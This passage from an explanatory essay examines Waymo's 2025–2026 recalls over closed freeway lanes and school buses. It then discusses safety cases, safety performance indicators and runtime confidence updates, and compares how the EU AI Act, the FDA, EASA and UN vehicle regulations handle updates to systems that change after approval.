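### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The following April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place.

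On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

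The remedy changed the recognition and the priorities, and made cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The fault returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo recorded eight more events in closed freeway lanes. An update on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

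California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department cited the construction zones and an event on Highway 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

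Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the final fix was still in development at the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn events.

| | School buses | Closed freeways, first recall | Closed freeways, second recall |
|---|---|---|---|
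| Events behind the recall | From 22 September 2025 | 13, April to May 2026 | 11, October to November 2026 |
| Restriction on driving | None near schools | Freeways, in April and again from 19 May | All US freeways, in November |
| Software update | 5–17 November 2025 | 16–29 June 2026 | Interim update on 6 November, final fix unfinished |
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Events after the update | At least three in Austin by mid-December, more in January | Eight by 6 November | Three on 9 November |

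The June fix may have helped in many situations. Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars avoided, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate for either period. Wilkins also notes that the June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the autumn events involved the fifth and sixth. Some of the cars in those events may therefore never have needed or received the June fix.

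The events also came in groups. Twelve of the 13 spring events happened on two days, and the Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three cars entered the same closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so these events aren't independent, and seven cars in a closed lane may provide little more evidence about the software than one.

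Because a fleet's mistakes are correlated, one car's error shows where the others are likely to fail. If a report of the error reaches them within minutes, they can avoid that stretch of road long before anyone corrects the software.

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

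### A good crash record with recurring faults

Waymo describes the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology and points to its overall safety record. When it announced the first freeway recall, it claimed a 13-fold reduction (about 92%) in crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 170 million miles. By the end of June 2026, the claimed reduction was 95%. The published record improved over a period that included the 13 spring freeway events.

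These facts are consistent because the crash record is an average over all driving, and stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of it. An illegal pass also rarely ends in a crash. If the chance of hitting a child were 1 in 10,000 per pass, 25 passes would have only a 0.25% chance of producing at least one such collision. The absence of collisions therefore gives little information about how dangerous the passes were.

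The recalls don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Regulators and the public learn far more about the robotaxis' mistakes, because a human driver who passes a school bus or misreads a work zone doesn't trigger a recall. NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating a separate case from January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### Seconds and months

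The MH-96 and Waymo's fleet process both acted on incomplete evidence about their own performance, but they failed at different steps. The MH-96 adjusted its gain quickly and automatically, using one signal. When the controls saturated, that signal no longer showed the oscillation, so the autopilot raised the gain as it would for a stable aircraft. It needed an automatic safeguard, such as a rule that froze or lowered the gain whenever the controls saturated.

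Waymo's engineers had time to examine recordings, and they found a specific and plausible cause in the school bus cases. But the same dangerous outcome can have many causes. Fixing one leaves the others, and the next event may not occur until months after the cars return to service. At least 14 weeks passed between the resumption of freeway driving and the start of the autumn events. A few weeks without an event after an update are therefore weak evidence that it worked.

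The two freeway recalls also show that a company can reduce a risk before it understands the cause. Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the seven-car event in May, while the software fix took at least another four weeks to reach the first cars. Such a restriction works like a large change in a caution parameter, because it reduces exposure without changing the driving software. It also meant longer trips on ordinary streets. For the school buses, Waymo relied on the software fix alone, and its cars kept driving past schools while the district was still recording violations.

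## Safety cases and rules for changing an approved system

Waymo needed no federal approval before it installed its school bus fix, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and European cars generally need approval before they sell a product, and may need it again for a later update. Regulators must therefore decide which updates the original approval still covers. That depends largely on the argument the manufacturer made in its original application and the future changes it described there.

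### The argument behind an approval

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a stated setting. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security, and notes that certification increasingly requires one in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and healthcare.

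A safety case for the braking vehicle could start with the claim that the vehicle won't hit stationary obstacles. Three claims would support it: the sensors detect every obstacle at least 30 m away, the software starts full braking at least 16.7 m before the obstacle, and the brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s². A proof could support the claim about the software, but the other two need test results.

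This layout shows which evidence an update affects. Retraining the performance controller does not affect any of the three supporting claims. A new camera casts doubt on the first. Lowering the disturbance bound from 2 to 1 m/s² means the brakes must now always deliver 4 m/s², and the old tests may not show that they can. According to a survey cited by Wei and colleagues, engineers mostly trace such effects by hand. Wei and colleagues' own software links each claim to the design models and test results that support it, so engineers can see which parts of the argument to recheck when a model or result changes.

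### Measurements that can contradict a claim

A safety case can become false even if the system is not updated, for example when brakes wear out. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires safety performance indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that each indicator checks a particular claim in the safety case by comparing a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

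For the claim about the brakes, the indicator could be the deceleration in each full stop, with a threshold of 3 m/s². The earlier stop at 3.6 m/s² is consistent with the claim. A stop at 2.5 m/s² on an oily road contradicts it, but by then the vehicle has hit the obstacle. UL 4600 doesn't accept only "lagging" indicators, which count past harm. It also requires "leading" indicators, which warn before anyone gets hurt. For instance, the vehicle could brake briefly on an empty stretch of road each morning and report any deceleration below 4 m/s².

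An indicator can show no problem even when the claim it monitors is false. For example, daily tests on dry roads would never reveal a problem with oil. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators too, and judging the set inadequate if a crash happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator.

When an indicator shows a violation, the operator can lower the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or ground the whole fleet while engineers look for the cause. Ratiu and colleagues list several ways this can fail, including responding too late. Waymo, for example, issued its school bus fix only after repeated violations.

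UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to record which version of the system produced each measurement. Without that record, nobody could decide how much of an old version's mileage should count as evidence for a new one.

### Dynamic safety cases

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers keep revising while the system operates. The engineers identify uncertainties in the safety argument, monitor them, analyse the data, and change the system or the argument in response.

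*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) later added a way to calculate how much the risk has changed. It mainly addresses practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. Because nothing goes wrong at first, the system appears as safe as before.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centreline. One safety measure switches the network off when its position estimates go wrong. Before approval, this worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. Suppose the operator then lets the aircraft drift further before the switch-off, to get aircraft off the runway sooner. Judged by the original requirement, the measure fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi runs. Adding these results to the tests gives

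(24 + 6)/(32 + 10) ≈ 71%.

The four failures also mean that the runway markings were hard to see more often than expected, so the estimated probability of hard-to-see markings rises from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi runs, an increase of 49%. The official risk category is still "low", so an approval that specified only the category would not reflect the increase.

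If the operator also lets emergency braking start later, the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and unacceptable. At that rate, the aircraft would still have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi runs without leaving the runway.

The calculation is a good way to detect drift in a system with a clean record, but ten runs are too few to establish that drift has occurred. A safety measure that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten runs. Denney and Pai set the alarm at more than two failures in ten, which would occur in 47% of such samples even if the system hadn't changed. An operator who responded to every alarm would often be responding to noise. Denney and Pai intend the numbers only as an illustration, and they plan to carry the uncertainty in each estimate through to the final risk, which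 their software doesn't yet do.

### Updating confidence every ten frames

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) presents a method that updates confidence much more often. Herd and Heinemann apply it to a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites, the kind of place where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

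Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

belief = r/(r + s + 2),
disbelief = s/(r + s + 2),
uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 100%. In tests before deployment, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of 0.1%.

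During operation, the software checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Each group of ten frames produces its own opinion:

| Frames with a violation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| 1 | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| 10 | 0% | 83% | 17% |

The software then has to combine this with the opinion from before deployment. If it simply added up the observations, it would react very slowly. Even if all ten frames were violations, belief in the network would only fall from 95.6% to 95.2%, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones.

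Herd and Heinemann change this in two ways. They add uncertainty to the original opinion, since the test data may not have been representative, and this gives new observations more influence. After adding the observations, they also apply a penalty that moves some of the belief directly to disbelief and grows with the number of violations in the ten frames. In their simulation, belief dropped as soon as the network missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, then recovered slowly.

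The update changes the confidence in a claim, not the network, and is meant to trigger a decision. An operator could set a limit on disbelief and, when disbelief exceeds it, adjust the system's settings, exclude a type of situation or add human supervision. Engineers could also collect more data on the situation and retrain the network. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when the drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period, so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth. For a fast-moving vehicle, that delay could be dangerous.

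The rule for counting frames is too lenient for the claim it is used to support. A network originally found to miss only 4% of cones could miss 40% in every frame without ever committing a violation, so belief in it would keep rising. Frames without cones also count in the network's favour, so an hour on a road without cones would increase confidence in its ability to detect them. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they may show the same cones.

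A bigger obstacle is that the simulator has the location of every cone, while a car on a real road has no record of the cones it failed to detect unless another sensor or a later review finds them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many safety components, to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4), reprinted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, doesn't count a change as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

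An equivalent plan for the braking vehicle could let the software vary the extra braking distance between 0 and 10 m. The assessor could check the whole range at once, because no value in it weakens the envelope's proof. A certified region of neural network parameters could serve the same purpose for a learned risk model. But Article 43(4) doesn't limit how wide the range may be. A manufacturer could also propose to lower the disturbance bound whenever enough good stops had accumulated, and the assessor would have to judge the statistical rule for lowering the bound as well as its current value.

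Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a learning system's future inputs. This plausibly covers a risk model that retrains on its own successful interventions. The article requires measures against such feedback loops but doesn't specify which ones.

The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. Its preamble describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

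None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems by October 2026, which covers quality management.

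Even in 2028, the rules will apply directly to only some of the machines discussed so far. They will cover insulin pumps because medical devices are on the Act's main list of products. Most of the Act doesn't apply to products on a second list, which includes cars and aircraft. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, which would include many industrial robots, to that list. Lawmakers intend the separate laws for these products to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15, including the one on feedback loops. The exception for changes determined in advance is in Article 43, so it won't automatically carry over.

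The amendment may also discourage some improvements. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a model before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. It must then meet all the requirements. A manufacturer that knows of a weakness in an old design might therefore prefer a small patch to a thorough redesign.

### Predetermined changes to American medical devices

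The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cleared the iLet insulin pump, already has a system for approving changes in advance. In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application for a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application.

The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol that specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The plan can include updates that the software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. A change that fails the protocol's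 tests falls outside the plan.

For example, if the plan for a glucose controller allowed retraining on new patients' data, it might require the new version to predict low glucose at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test cases. The FDA would review the test before the new version existed. The iLet's everyday learning differs from this retraining because it follows a fixed procedure. Changing that procedure would be a modification.

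Congress added a protection against gradual drift. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has been changed under a plan, they may compare the new device only with the version the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, a long series of small changes could lead to a device very different from any the FDA had reviewed.

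### Aircraft and road vehicles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train beforehand and freeze at approval, not learning in operation. Flight data can still help train a later version, but that version goes through approval as a change to the aircraft. The FAA's distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI leads to a similar practice. EASA's position may change, because the 2026 amendment requires the EU to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components.

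Many countries outside the United States approve vehicles under UN regulations. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to assess whether each software update affects an approved system. If it does, they must apply for an extension of the approval or for a new one. The regulation defines an update as a package that installs a new version or new settings. This definition fits a release sent to a fleet, but not the changes a car makes to its own risk model while driving.

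UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes in service, have a process for closing any safety gaps they reveal, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service.

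| Rules | Learning during operation | Changes without fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (products from August 2028) | Allowed, with measures against feedback loops | Those determined in advance and covered by the first assessment |
| FDA change control plans | Allowed if the plan describes it | Those that follow the authorised plan and pass its tests |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Outside its scope | No special route for learning systems |
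| UN Regulations 156 and 157 | No specific provision | Updates that don't affect an approved system |

### Checking changes first or correcting hazards quickly

Approving a bounded set of changes in advance lets the assessor examine a safety case whose argument holds for every permitted version. After that, the assessor has to check only that each update stayed within the limits. If the manufacturer could change anything, the argument might no longer apply to the system in use.

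But limits on each product aren't enough when products depend on one another. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hospital with four connected AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk from surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets off alarms less readily for those with low risk scores. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. This makes it more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its risk scores mean. As a result, the ward monitor may miss patients who are deteriorating, even though nobody has changed the monitor and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

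Waymo's school bus fault also came from an interaction between two components, but Waymo controls the whole car and could have tested them together. The hospital's systems come from four suppliers, and each supplier may lack access to the others' software.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change is substantial. CERRE discusses a company that periodically retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications. The type of data stays the same, but the system's accuracy for different groups of people may change. A broad initial assessment would cover this at a higher cost to the provider, while a narrow one would leave the customer to deal with reassessment later. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial change.

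The argument against prior approval is that a known hazard stays on the road during the review. Waymo began installing its school bus fix within a week of approving it. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 26 million more miles during a three-month review, using software the company knew was faulty. But the cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix, and an outside reviewer might have asked for better evidence that it worked. The reviewer would have relied on largely the same recordings as Waymo, though, so it isn't clear that a review would have revealed the other causes.

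Fixes can be delayed for reasons other than approval. Waymo's final fix for closed freeway lanes didn't need approval, but it was still unfinished weeks after the problem returned. The restriction on freeway driving protected people in the meantime.

Regulators could therefore treat restrictions differently from other changes. A manufacturer's original safety case could list restrictions, such as a lower speed or a ban on certain roads, and the indicator that triggers each one. The system or its operator could then apply a restriction immediately. Lifting a restriction or changing the risk model would require evidence and, for larger changes, approval. In the braking example, the vehicle could start braking at 20 m as soon as its brakes seemed weak, but it would need a review before returning to 16.7 m.

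This works only where the more cautious action is known in advance. An insulin pump that responds to uncertainty by giving less insulin protects the user from low glucose, but can cause dangerously high glucose if it does so for long. A ward monitor that sets off more alarms may lead nurses to ignore them. For such systems, the assessor would have to examine the restriction, including how long it may last, as carefully as any other change.
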